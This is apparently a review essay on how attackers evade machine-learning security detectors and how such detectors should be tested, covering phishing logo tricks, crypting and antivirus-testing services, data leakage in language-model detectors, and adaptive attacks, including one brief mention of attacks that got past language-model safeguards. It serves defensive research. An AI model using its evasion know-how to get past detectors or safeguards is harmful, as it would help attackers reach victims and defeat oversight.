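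The laboratory pages had all evaded a detector that the researchers had trained, which caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. Three of the four alterations, including a new background image, fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did. Pages with added typing errors were easier to spot, as were the pages that real phishers had made. Evasion can therefore make a page less convincing, but the laboratory pages show that it doesn't have to. Yuan and colleagues had told the participants that the study was about phishing, so people at work would probably do worse on all of these pages.

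### Several layers, and models that change

Most research attacks a single model, whereas real products put other checks around it. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include an employee of Meta, describe how Facebook deals with a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link. The spammer has to get past four layers:

- Automation: is a script or bot performing the action? This layer also stops people from probing the system with rapid repeated queries.
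- Access: did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
- Activity: does the account behave differently from a normal user, for example by acting much faster?
- Application: is the content itself forbidden?

The image classifiers that researchers usually attack belong to the last layer. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post at different times. This makes the step-by-step search from the previous section much harder, because it needs a clear result from each test. A layered defence of this kind is easier to arrange on a platform that can monitor everything its users do than in a program on a customer's laptop. Apruzzese and colleagues also warn that complexity doesn't make a system robust. In another contest they examined, people with expert knowledge easily fooled malware detectors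 whose designers had prepared for evasion.

Retraining also makes evasion harder. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that such attacks are least practical against detectors that keep changing, and criticises earlier reviews for ignoring this. A new version of a model separates malicious from benign files slightly differently, so a file that barely passed the old version may fail the new one.

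An attacker who takes s days to find an evasion can use it for at most R − s days if the owner replaces the model every R days and each replacement breaks the evasion. Cylance normally retrained about every six months, so an attacker who found an evasion in a week could have used it for up to 175 days. With weekly retraining, the evasion would expire at about the time the attacker found it.

This argument is weakest in assuming that each replacement breaks the evasion. Successive versions of a detector usually learn from much the same data, so an evasion may well transfer from one to the next, especially if the attacker has left some margin. Retraining works best when the new data include the evasive file with the correct label, which requires someone to have caught it.

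### Whether robustness is worth its price

Making a detector harder to fool takes staff and computing time, and it can make the detector less accurate in ordinary use. Suppose a hardened model wrongly flags 0.2% of benign files instead of 0.1%. An organisation that checks 100,000 benign files a day then gets 200 false alerts instead of 100, even if no one attacks the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that designers estimate what an attacker would gain and spend to judge how likely an attack is, then weigh that likelihood and the possible damage against the price of a defence. A small firm that faces only untargeted attacks will often do better to spend the money elsewhere. *A No-Defense Defense* reaches the same view about network intrusion detectors, and considers most of their defences against gradient-based attacks expensive and of little use. A vendor has to weigh greater possible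 damage, because one way of evading its product may work against all of its customers.

Many practitioners seem to have decided against countermeasures. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that asked hundreds of them about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?" That is weak evidence about how often attacks happen. In a survey from the year before, many developers admitted that they had never thought about securing their models, so some practitioners may be unconcerned because they haven't looked for attacks. Forecasts that attacks would be common haven't been much better grounded. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or crafted inputs by 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for crafted inputs that year and found little sign of them.

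### What phishers did to a commercial detector

They began by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The database contains only what people notice and report, so it would probably miss evasions that are hard to notice.

They then got access to the logs of a leading security company's phishing detector. The product combines several image classifiers, which look for features such as a known logo or a login form, and gives each web page a score. It blocks or allows most pages by itself and sends the uncertain ones to analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 of them as uncertain.

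Two of the researchers inspected screenshots of these pages independently, asked whether each could be a deliberate attempt to confuse the detector, and stopped once they had 100 candidates. That took about 4,600 pages. The remaining 98% had confused the detector because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo. The 100 candidates used these tricks, often several at once:

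| Trick | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires knowledge of the model. If the uninspected half of the pile was similar, it held about 100 more such pages.

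This supports the sceptics, because the researchers found no sign of gradient methods and ordinary change in the world caused far more trouble than attackers did, much as Sommer and Paxson would have expected. It also supports the people who worry about evasion, because real attackers were trying to get past a machine-learning detector and had some success. An employee who types a password into a phishing page with a blurred logo is harmed just as much as if the phisher had used gradient methods.

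Research mostly studies the methods missing from the logs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used image data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusions. According to the team's conference slides, only three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

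The logs can't rule out that some attackers used gradients, because a screenshot doesn't reveal how the page was designed. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that only the attacker could say for certain. The choice of pages matters more, because they looked at pages the detector was unsure about. An attacker with a good copy of the detector would keep changing a page until it looked clearly benign, and that page would not have been in the sample. Yuan and colleagues later described the 9,000 pages as false negatives, but the original account says only that the detector was unsure about them.

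### Larger and more recent samples

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a much larger collection of 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They ran published research detectors, which compare a page's logo or whole appearance with those of known brands. Six detectors missed an average of 38.6% of the pages that imitated brands they covered, although some had done much better in their developers' own tests.

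About half of the misses by one detector, Phishpedia, came from an out-of-date list of reference logos rather than from clever attackers. When Ji and colleagues added newer logos of the same brands, the share of pages it caught rose from 74.5% to 88.0%. Phishpedia also wrongly flagged 16% of legitimate pages, which would make it unusable in most offices whether or not anyone tried to evade it.

But attackers also contributed to the failures. Ji and colleagues went through 6,000 missed pages by hand and found phishers removing logos or login forms, changing a logo's colours and choosing designs that the detector would mistake for something harmless. The researchers then altered logos themselves, using similar visible changes as well as computed changes that people can hardly see. Both kinds seriously weakened logo-based detectors, and computed changes made against one detector also worked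 against others. So crafted evasion works, at least against research models, though the phishers in the sample seem to have succeeded with simpler methods.

*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied messages that had passed every filter at a large travel-technology company and four other firms whose email it protects. Between January and October 2024, employees reported 5,181 messages that experts then confirmed as malicious. That is about 500 a month out of roughly 50 million delivered, or one in 100,000.

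Of these messages, 1,551 led to a working fake login page, and 73% of those pages imitated that of one of the five companies, so their senders had picked a target. This goes against the premise that attackers don't care whom they hit, though perhaps only for the small share of attacks that get past good filters. Boulila and colleagues offer two explanations, and both may be true. Attackers who study a company may be better at getting past its filters, or employees may be quicker to recognise a fake of a page they use every day.

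The senders had also adapted to the filters. Many filters treat newly registered web addresses as suspicious, because phishers used to register an address and send their messages almost immediately. In the 2024 sample, the median gap between registration and delivery was 24 days. Waiting that long takes an attacker almost no effort. Boulila and colleagues also found attackers exploiting a bug that kept email filters from extracting a web address hidden in a QR code. Somebody must have discovered that bug, probably by testing, so this looks like crafted evasion, although the target was the software that reads the message and not a learned model.

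### The market for testing malware before release

Attackers can pay for services that check whether various antivirus programs would detect their malware. According to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, AVCheck was one of the largest of these services. American, Dutch and Finnish authorities shut it down together. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* dates the seizure of AVCheck and three related sites to 27 May 2025.

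The related sites sold crypting. The American announcement, which Dissent (2025) reposted as *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, describes this as using software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. With both services, a customer could carry out the search described in the previous section by altering a file, seeing which products still flagged it and altering it again. A criminal could also test files on VirusTotal, but VirusTotal shares uploads with antivirus companies, so each test would help defenders.

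This is strong evidence against the idea that attackers rarely test against real detectors. Such a business needs paying customers, and the Netherlands Police report that suspects in Operation Endgame, a series of international actions against malware services, commonly used services such as AVCheck. It also weakens Sommer and Paxson's point about effort and expertise, since customers can buy both from a provider that spreads the cost among them.

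The police call such services essential for malware attacks, but they had just closed one and had reason to stress its importance. Their account doesn't give the number of customers or how much of the tested malware later got through, and it doesn't show that anyone was studying machine-learning models. Antivirus products combine signatures, rules and learned models, and a customer who only learns that a product raised no alert can't tell which part failed. So even if the sceptics are right that hardly anyone attacks the model itself, they could be wrong that evasion is mostly guesswork.

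### Whether AI makes the search cheaper

Most of the sceptics' case rests on the amount of skilled labour that crafted evasion requires. Berlin's remark about the engineering is from 2022, and the contest in which one person needed 12 days is from 2021. AI agents that write and test software could now do part of this work, so those estimates may be out of date.

More computing alone brings an attacker diminishing returns. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses the gradient to find promising places in a file to change, then tries many candidate changes at each step and keeps the best. Trying more candidates raised the success rate, but the gains eventually became small because the gradient had already picked out the changes that mattered. Real attackers may not compute gradients, according to the paper, and its assumption is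 that they would run a similar search with randomly chosen candidates. On that assumption, gradients make the search more efficient but aren't required.

This result is about automated search and doesn't measure what a language model adds. A more useful figure would be the full cost of each working evasion, including failed attempts, computing and human supervision. If each attempt costs c and a share p of the attempts succeed, the average cost is c / p. Evasions can therefore be cheap even when most attempts fail. At a hypothetical $2 an attempt and a 5% success rate, each evasion would cost $40. The success rate would also have to come from attempts against a complete, current product, since a single research model is easier to fool.

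Even a low figure wouldn't by itself mean that criminals will switch to AI, because they would compare it with the price of a service like AVCheck and with the old tricks, which cost almost nothing. AI would probably matter most to attackers whose other methods have stopped working, or who want a different file for every victim so that the vendor has no common pattern to find.

### Why detected attacks are a biased sample

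Investigators mostly study attacks that somebody noticed, so they tend to miss the best evasions. Suppose attackers launch 1,000 crude evasions and 100 crafted ones, and defenders discover half of the crude ones but only 5% of the crafted ones. The defenders' records then show 500 crude evasions and 5 crafted ones, so crafted attacks appear to make up about 1% of evasions when they really make up about 9%.

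The bias can also be in the other direction. Boulila and colleagues looked only at email that had got past the filters, so careful attackers make up a larger share of their sample than of phishing in general, though the sample still leaves out every message that no employee recognised. Correcting for this requires knowing how many attacks of each kind go unseen, which is the number in dispute.

The Netherlands Police may already hold the best evidence. They say their investigation produced key evidence about AVCheck's administrators and users. If the seized records include the tests, they could show how many versions of a program a typical customer tried and how often the last version evaded every antivirus product. These records would cover successful evasions as well as failed ones, because customers ran the tests before any victim's detector was involved.

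The closure is also a natural experiment. If testing services do much to help malware evade detection, antivirus products should have caught a larger share of new malware the first time they scanned it in the weeks after 27 May 2025, until the closed service's customers found another.

Vendors could test whether attackers tailor files to a detection model by replacing it without announcing the change. If attackers had fitted their files to the old model, fewer should get through at first, and the miss rate should climb again within days or weeks as they adapt. If they had ignored the model, the miss rate should settle at a new level and stay there for a while. A slow climb over many months would be weak evidence of adaptation, because detectors also get worse with age as ordinary software changes.

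Checking a random sample of the items that a detector passed as benign would avoid the bias altogether, but it would take a lot of work. At the five companies, reported malicious messages made up one in 100,000 of those delivered. Even if the true share were ten times as high, analysts would have to read about 300,000 messages to find 30 malicious ones, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. Legal limits also prevented Boulila and colleagues from examining the rest of the employees' email.

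Answering the narrower question of whether attackers use gradients would take forensic methods for working out, from an altered file or page, how someone produced it. On a poster about their work, Apruzzese and colleagues called for research on such methods and acknowledged that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)!"

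## What a test of a security detector should measure

A test should measure how well a detector performs both against attackers who adapt to it and against those who don't, because nobody knows what share of attackers adapt. Most published scores come from static tests, which use a fixed set of examples. At best, these scores estimate how well the detector would perform against attackers who don't adapt. Many are too high even for that, because the test examples differ from what the detector will encounter in use.

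### Why static scores are often too high

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, described ten common mistakes in research on machine-learning security systems and looked for them in 30 papers from four leading conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then discussed it with a third. Every paper made at least three of the mistakes. Sampling bias, where the data don't represent what the system will meet in use, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where a system learns from information it wouldn't have in practice, affected 73%.

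The reviewers chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, but the researchers who wrote them largely agreed with the criticism. All 49 who answered a survey accepted that at least one of the mistakes might affect their paper, and they named 2.8 mistakes on average.

An experiment with Android apps illustrates how much sampling bias can matter. Arp and colleagues rebuilt a published detector, Drebin, and tried it on 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store and 1,000 malicious ones from two Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when the malicious apps also came from Google Play. One of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless was Google Play's own web address, so the detector had partly learned to tell which store an app came from. A tester who looked only at accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct,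 would hardly have noticed the problem, because accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. It fell so little because ten out of every eleven apps were harmless.

Shortcuts like this do more damage in security than elsewhere, because attackers can imitate them, as the Cylance bypass showed.

Arp and colleagues also warn against removing examples with uncertain labels from the test data, since a detector in use can't skip difficult cases. This advice is hard to follow, because a tester who doesn't know whether a file is malicious can't tell whether the detector classified it correctly. Joyce and colleagues, for instance, left such files out.

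### Training on the future

A common way to test a detector is to shuffle a collection of files, train on most of them and test on the rest. Both sets then contain files from the whole period the collection covers. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a detector trained on a December version will probably recognise the March version in the test. In real use, it would have to recognise the December version after training only on the March one, and new families would keep appearing.

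Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malicious, a share they chose because estimates for Android ranged from 6% to almost 19%. They tested Drebin and another published detector, MaMaDroid, and reported the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of malicious items that a detector catches:

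F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Order of the apps | Malicious share | Drebin F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

MaMaDroid's developers had reported scores of up to 0.99 in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious. Here, using a realistic share of malware lowered its score from 0.97 to 0.83, and putting the apps in chronological order lowered it to 0.32.

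In the last row, where 90% of the apps are malicious, MaMaDroid scores 0.96, but a program that flagged every app without examining it would score 0.95. An unrealistically high share of malware can therefore hide a detector's decline over time.

Pendlebury and colleagues drew up three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Within each test period, the malicious and benign examples must come from the same time. If all the malware is older, a detector may simply learn to recognise old software.
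- The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in real use.

They also proposed a measure, the area under time, that averages a detector's score over N months:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (f(k) + f(k+1)) / 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

where f(k) is the score in month k. A detector that stayed perfect would have an AUT of 1. Over 24 months the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used the same features as Drebin. A buyer who went by the developers' published scores would have picked MaMaDroid, the worst of the three. Drebin did better than the neural network for the first few months, so the best choice also depends on how soon the owner will retrain.

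Few owners would leave a detector unchanged for two years, and the two-year averages are too pessimistic for those who retrain theirs. But *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, found that performance may not stay consistent over time even with retraining.

Ordering the examples by date captures a little of how attackers adapt, because some of the 2016 malware writers had presumably responded to the detectors they encountered. But none had responded to the detector being tested, so even a well-designed static test doesn't measure how well it handles attackers who adapt to it.

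### Duplicates and wrong labels

Programs that search source code for vulnerabilities have been tested just as badly. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that StarCoder2, an open language model for code, had an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul, a popular dataset, but only 3.09% on PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset they had built.

In the BigVul dataset, a function is labelled vulnerable if developers changed it while fixing a security flaw. But developers often tidy up other code at the same time, and an earlier check found that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable actually were. In BigVul's test set, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions were exact copies of functions in the training set. In another dataset, the figure was 18.9%. For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues removed the copies, used stricter labelling rules, and put the oldest 80%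 of the code in the training set and the newest 10% in the test set.

A cleaner test explains only part of the fall in F1 from 68% to 3%. The model that scored 3.09% had learned from BigVul's bad labels, and after training on PrimeVul it reached 18.05%. F1 also tends to fall when positive examples are rarer, and only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions were vulnerable. Ding and colleagues therefore also used a measure that doesn't depend on how rare the flaws are: the share of vulnerable functions the model missed when its threshold allowed no more than 0.5% false positives. By this measure the model was of little use even on BigVul, where it missed 69% of vulnerable functions. On PrimeVul it missed 97%, and 90% after training on PrimeVul.

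Accuracy, by contrast, rose from 96.2% on BigVul to 97.1% on PrimeVul. A program that labelled every PrimeVul test function safe would have been 97.3% accurate.

Another of their tests pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, which shares at least 80% of its text. A model that has only learned what risky code tends to look like will give both the same label. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 labelled both correctly in 2.3% of the pairs and labelled both safe in 88.3%. These results describe models from 2024 or earlier, but *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) still uses the pairs to compare newer systems.

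### Language models as detectors

Language models are trained on a large part of the internet, and their makers seldom publish a list of the training data. Testers therefore can't easily tell whether a model is recognising an attack or repeating a memorised answer. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that leading security and software conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls. In 65% of the papers, test data had leaked into training or probably had. More than half of those cases were only probable, usually because the test data had been public before the model's training ended.

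Leakage inflates scores by varying amounts. When Evertz and colleagues deliberately leaked 20% of the test data into a model's later training, F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. *RustMizan* (2026) reports a much larger effect. After a small model trained on contaminated data, its score for finding the exact lines with a flaw rose from 6.3 to 78.7. Harmless rewriting of the test code removed up to 71 points of such inflation. But some contaminated models still did well on the easier question of whether the code had a flaw at all, so rewriting isn't a complete remedy.

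Testers can also use examples from after the model's training. *JavaVulBench* (2026) splits each model's test set into flaws published before and after the model's cutoff, and *From Lab to Reality* (2025) tests models on recently disclosed flaws. Leakage doesn't explain every result. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found no significant difference in how often models reasoned wrongly about flaws from before and after their training.

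A model's maker can also change it without changing its name. Evertz and colleagues ran the same test of hate-speech detection on three versions of GPT-4, and the versions caught 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts. In 74% of the papers they reviewed, the description was too vague to identify the model. A tester has to record the exact version, and an owner has to test again after each update.

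In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) used a recent model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to detect malware. The model read reports of what each program did in a sandbox, an isolated computer for safely running suspicious files. It caught 96.2% of 500 malicious programs but wrongly flagged 8.8% of 500 harmless ones. Saul and colleagues considered this false positive rate too high for practical use, since most files a detector would check are harmless.

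The researchers got much better results by having the language model write detection rules. It produced 13,998 rules from one month's malware. They discarded any that matched a harmless program from that month or failed other checks, which left 8,648. Their full system, Trident, takes a majority vote among the rules, an ordinary detector and the language model. Over the following twelve months of data, it caught 96.4% of the malware with a false positive rate of 0.03%. The ordinary detector's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after a year, while Trident's stayed at 0.975.

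The model's training data ran to January 2025, so it might have included information about the test programs, which dated from 2019 and 2020. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated the work with malware first seen in 2026. The new rules caught 93.9% of 589 programs, almost the same as the 94.2% in the original test. This is good evidence that the original result didn't come from the model remembering the test programs. However, they couldn't obtain new harmless programs, so the false positive rate was measured only on the older ones.

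Nobody who wrote malware in 2019 was trying to evade Trident. Most of the programs its rules missed left very little in the sandbox reports. Some had crashed, and others had probably detected the sandbox and hidden their behaviour. An attacker who knew about Trident would have a reason to hide malware's behaviour more often, and only an adaptive test could measure how much that would help.

### What an adaptive test has to specify

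*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it. No existing dataset can contain such attacks. *Machine Learning in Computer Security is Difficult to Fix* (Communications of the ACM) points out that testers have to simulate them against the particular system.

The result depends heavily on what the test allows the attacker to know. The attacker might have the whole model, know only its general design, or only be able to send files and see the verdicts. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing test should at least reveal the model's design and training method and let the attacker query it. Arp and colleagues recommend full access where possible, following an old principle of cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.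 Full access is a fairly realistic assumption for antivirus software that anyone can buy, but less so for a detector that runs only inside a bank.

The tester must also decide which changes to permit. Research on images usually limits how much each pixel may change. A malware test has to require that the altered program still runs and still does its harm. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) also lets a file grow by at most 5%. Such a limit makes results comparable, but a real attacker may be willing to exceed it. If the test permits too narrow a range of changes, it will make the detector look safer than it is.

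A budget limits the number of tries an attacker gets. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* allows its attack up to 40 search steps at each of six levels and describes much larger searches as too slow for a real attacker. Athalye and colleagues object to limits on computing power. They argue that a defence is no more robust if finding an evasion takes ten seconds instead of one.

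If the attacker has a private copy of the detector, there is little reason for a test to limit the attacker's computing time, since a few more hours hardly matter. A limit makes more sense for a live system that somebody is watching.

On a live system, the queries that get flagged matter most, because each one may get the attacker's account suspended. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) therefore argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that testers should count flagged queries separately. They found that existing attacks caused many flagged queries, and designed new attacks that caused 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer. A test could therefore allow the attacker a million queries to a private copy of the system but only ten flagged queries on the live one.

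A test also has to hold the false positive rate fixed, since nobody can evade a detector that flags everything. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* reports how often the attacks succeed at false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

Finally, the test needs a stopping rule. When an attack fails, the detector may be strong or the attack may be poor, and the tester has to find out which. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and Athalye and colleagues suggest several checks. An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, since in a malware test, for example, it could turn the file into a harmless program. Allowing larger changes should raise the success rate, and a search with many steps should do better than a single step. If any of these checks fails, the attack is faulty and the tester should repair it before drawing conclusions. The tester can reasonably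 stop when the attack passes the checks and further effort no longer raises its success rate. If the developer then changes the detector, the test has to start again with an attacker who knows about the change.

One successful attack is enough to show that a detector can fail, but even a thorough test can't prove that it is safe, because that would require ruling out every possible attack.

### How adaptive attacks overturned published defences

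Image recognition provides the clearest record of what happens when outsiders adapt their attacks to a defence. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. The developers had argued that each would resist an attacker who knew everything about it. Seven of the nine made the gradient useless, so an attacker could no longer use it to calculate which small changes to a picture would mislead the model. Such pictures still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found other ways to produce them, defeating six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

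One defence resized each picture at random before passing it to the model. Under the strongest attack the defence's developers had tried, the model classified 32.8% of pictures correctly. They had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over many random resizings, and accuracy fell to zero.

One of the two defences that survived was adversarial training, which trains a model on evasive examples. A model trained this way still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack, which shows that adaptive tests can distinguish a partly effective defence from a useless one.

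Developers responded by running adaptive tests themselves, and by 2020 almost every new defence came with one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and got past all of them. Most gave no more protection than an ordinary model. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. A vendor's report of an adaptive test is therefore weak evidence unless the tester had a real interest in breaking the detector.

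*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also got past safeguards for language models.

The image results don't carry over directly to malware, because malware, unlike an image, still has to run after someone changes it. But security has had similar reversals, as with Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector.

Adaptive tests take a lot of expert work. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate them, since no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to do so with AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench*. Their agent defeated 75% of image defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research, and an agent with a stronger model defeated 21% of the real ones. Those models date from early 2025, and later ones would probably do better, which would help small vendors afford adaptive tests but also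 help attackers search for evasions.

### Measures suited to an opponent

A detector's miss rate describes a single attempt by an attacker who isn't learning. Three other quantities better describe a contest with an attacker who adapts: how much effort the attacker needs to find a first evasion, how many installations of the detector it then works against, and how long it keeps working.

The usual measure of an attacker's effort is the number of queries. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) reports both the share of malware files that an attack gets past a detector and the average number of queries per success. Readers need both numbers because an attack that gives up on difficult files will have a low average, which makes the detector look weak even if most files never get through.

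Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, avoid this problem by calculating the cheapest possible evasion for each phishing page. They give every change a cost, and define

S(B) = share of detected phishing pages that an attacker with budget B can't get past the detector

A change that a phisher could make within a day counts as about one unit of effort, and one that takes several weeks counts as about four. In a static test, four types of model trained on 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features, had areas under the ROC curve between 0.979 and 0.995, where 1 is perfect. Yet the median effort needed to evade each model was only 2 units, and most of the changes involved just three features that are easy to alter.

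Allagan and colleagues also prove that if at least half the pages can evade detection with a single change of the lowest-cost kind, the median evasion cost can't exceed the cost of that change, which is true almost by definition. Their more useful finding is that four quite different models had similarly low evasion costs, which suggests that a developer would gain more from better features than from a better model.

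These costs are estimates, and the researchers altered rows in a table rather than working web pages. They treated an older web address as expensive because most phishing campaigns last less than three days. But the phishers whom Boulila and colleagues studied waited a few weeks. Testers should base such costs on attackers' observed behaviour and update them.

A tester can measure the share of installations exposed by trying each working evasion against the versions, settings and additional filters that customers use. If an evasion gets past a product everywhere, but half the customers also have an email filter that stops it, 50% of installations are exposed. Proofpoint's second scoring service gave some customers this kind of protection.

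The time to fix should be counted from the first use of an evasion until the repair reaches customers, including the time before anyone notices. The researchers reported that Cylance's home edition was still vulnerable seven weeks after they published. A vendor can practise by having a team use an evasion without warning the analysts, then timing how long the analysts take to find and fix it. The team should then try variations to check that the repair stops the general method as well as the specific example.

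The three quantities fit together in a simple formula. If finding an evasion costs an attacker C, and it works against a share s of n installations for t days, then

cost per exposed installation per day = C / (n × s × t)

For example, an evasion that costs $4,000 to find and works against 80% of 1,000 installations for five days costs the attacker $1 per affected installation per day. If the vendor fixes it in one day, the cost rises to $5. Making the evasion five times as expensive to find would have the same effect, so the vendor can work on whichever is easier.

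### An example with two detectors

As an invented example, suppose an organisation faces 1,000 attacks a day and has to choose between two detectors with the same false positive rate. Detector A misses 0.1% of ordinary attacks, but adaptive attackers can always get past it. Detector B misses 2% of ordinary attacks, but adaptive attackers can get past it only one day in 30, because they need 29 days to find each new evasion and the detector's maker blocks it within a day.

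If p is the share of attacks that are adaptive, m the miss rate for ordinary attacks and o the share of days on which adaptive attackers can get through, then

attacks missed per day = 1,000 × ((1 − p) × m + p × o)

| Adaptive share | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 1% | 11 | 20 |
| 2% | 21 | 20 |
| 10% | 101 | 21 |

A static test would show only the top row, where A looks twenty times better. But B lets through fewer attacks than A once the adaptive share exceeds about 1.9%.

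The crossing point depends on how much harm each kind of attack does. If an adaptive attack did five times as much damage as an ordinary one, B would become the better choice once about 0.4% of attacks were adaptive. The share of adaptive attacks may also depend on the detector, since more attackers have a reason to adapt if adapting always works. An organisation that chose A when 1% of attacks were adaptive might therefore see that share rise.

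On some days, B misses far more attacks than its average. When 10% of attacks are adaptive, it misses 18 on an ordinary day and 118 on the day when it is open to them. Running both detectors and acting on an alert from either would reduce the average to about four missed attacks a day, but staff would have to deal with the false positives from both.

### Whether worst-case tests exaggerate

Critics object that adaptive tests often assume an attacker who doesn't exist. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should describe at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would follow them. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises tests that count every query equally. In intrusion detection, a blocked query can lead to slower access, a blocked account or a call to an analyst.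 Even attacks designed to be stealthy needed a few hundred blocked queries, which the paper considers plenty to alert a defender.

An exaggerated test can lead an organisation to choose the worse detector. In the example, an organisation where 1% of attacks are adaptive would let through nine more attacks a day if it chose B because A had failed a worst-case test.

Supporters of adaptive tests accept part of this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that a defence proposed for security reasons should be tested against a realistic adversary, and Athalye and colleagues also want realistic assumptions. They mainly reply that a developer can't count on an attacker's ignorance. The Proofpoint and Cylance cases support this. A detector may be in use for years, and an attacker only has to learn how it works once.

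Worst-case tests can also be too lenient. The image tests allowed only changes that people could barely see, but a malware author can alter a file as much as they like as long as it still works. A failed attack gives only an upper limit on how robust a detector is, because a better attack may exist.

Testers can deal with much of the disagreement by reporting separate results for an attacker who knows nothing about the detector, one who can risk ten flagged queries, and one who has a complete copy. If a detector does well in the first two tests and badly in the third, its protection depends on keeping the model secret. A bank that runs the detector on its own servers might reasonably accept that, but a company that sells it as a download shouldn't.

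## The case for defences that act without waiting for approval

Even a detector that does well in tests only raises an alert, and the harm from an attack depends on how soon someone acts on it. Security vendors and some government officials argue that people are now too slow to do this. They say that intruders can spread through a network before an analyst has read the first alert, and that there is more work than any staff could get through. Delay can also do permanent damage, such as when an intruder copies medical records, whereas a defender can reconnect a computer that software isolated by mistake.

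### How fast intruders move

The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time they take to get from the first computer they control to another on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike introduced it in 2018. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's figures, and *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports those of its competitor ReliaQuest.

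| Vendor's report | Average breakout time | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2018 | 1 hour 58 minutes | |
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | 48 minutes | |
| CrowdStrike, 2026 | 29 minutes | 27 seconds |
| ReliaQuest, 2026 | 34 minutes | 4 minutes |

Both companies sell products that respond to attacks, so they benefit from alarming figures. But their averages and trends are similar. ReliaQuest's 34 minutes was 29% less than a year earlier, which puts its previous average at about 48 minutes, the same as CrowdStrike's. A more serious limitation is that the averages leave out attacks that defenders stopped on the first computer, because breakout time exists only for intruders who reached a second one.

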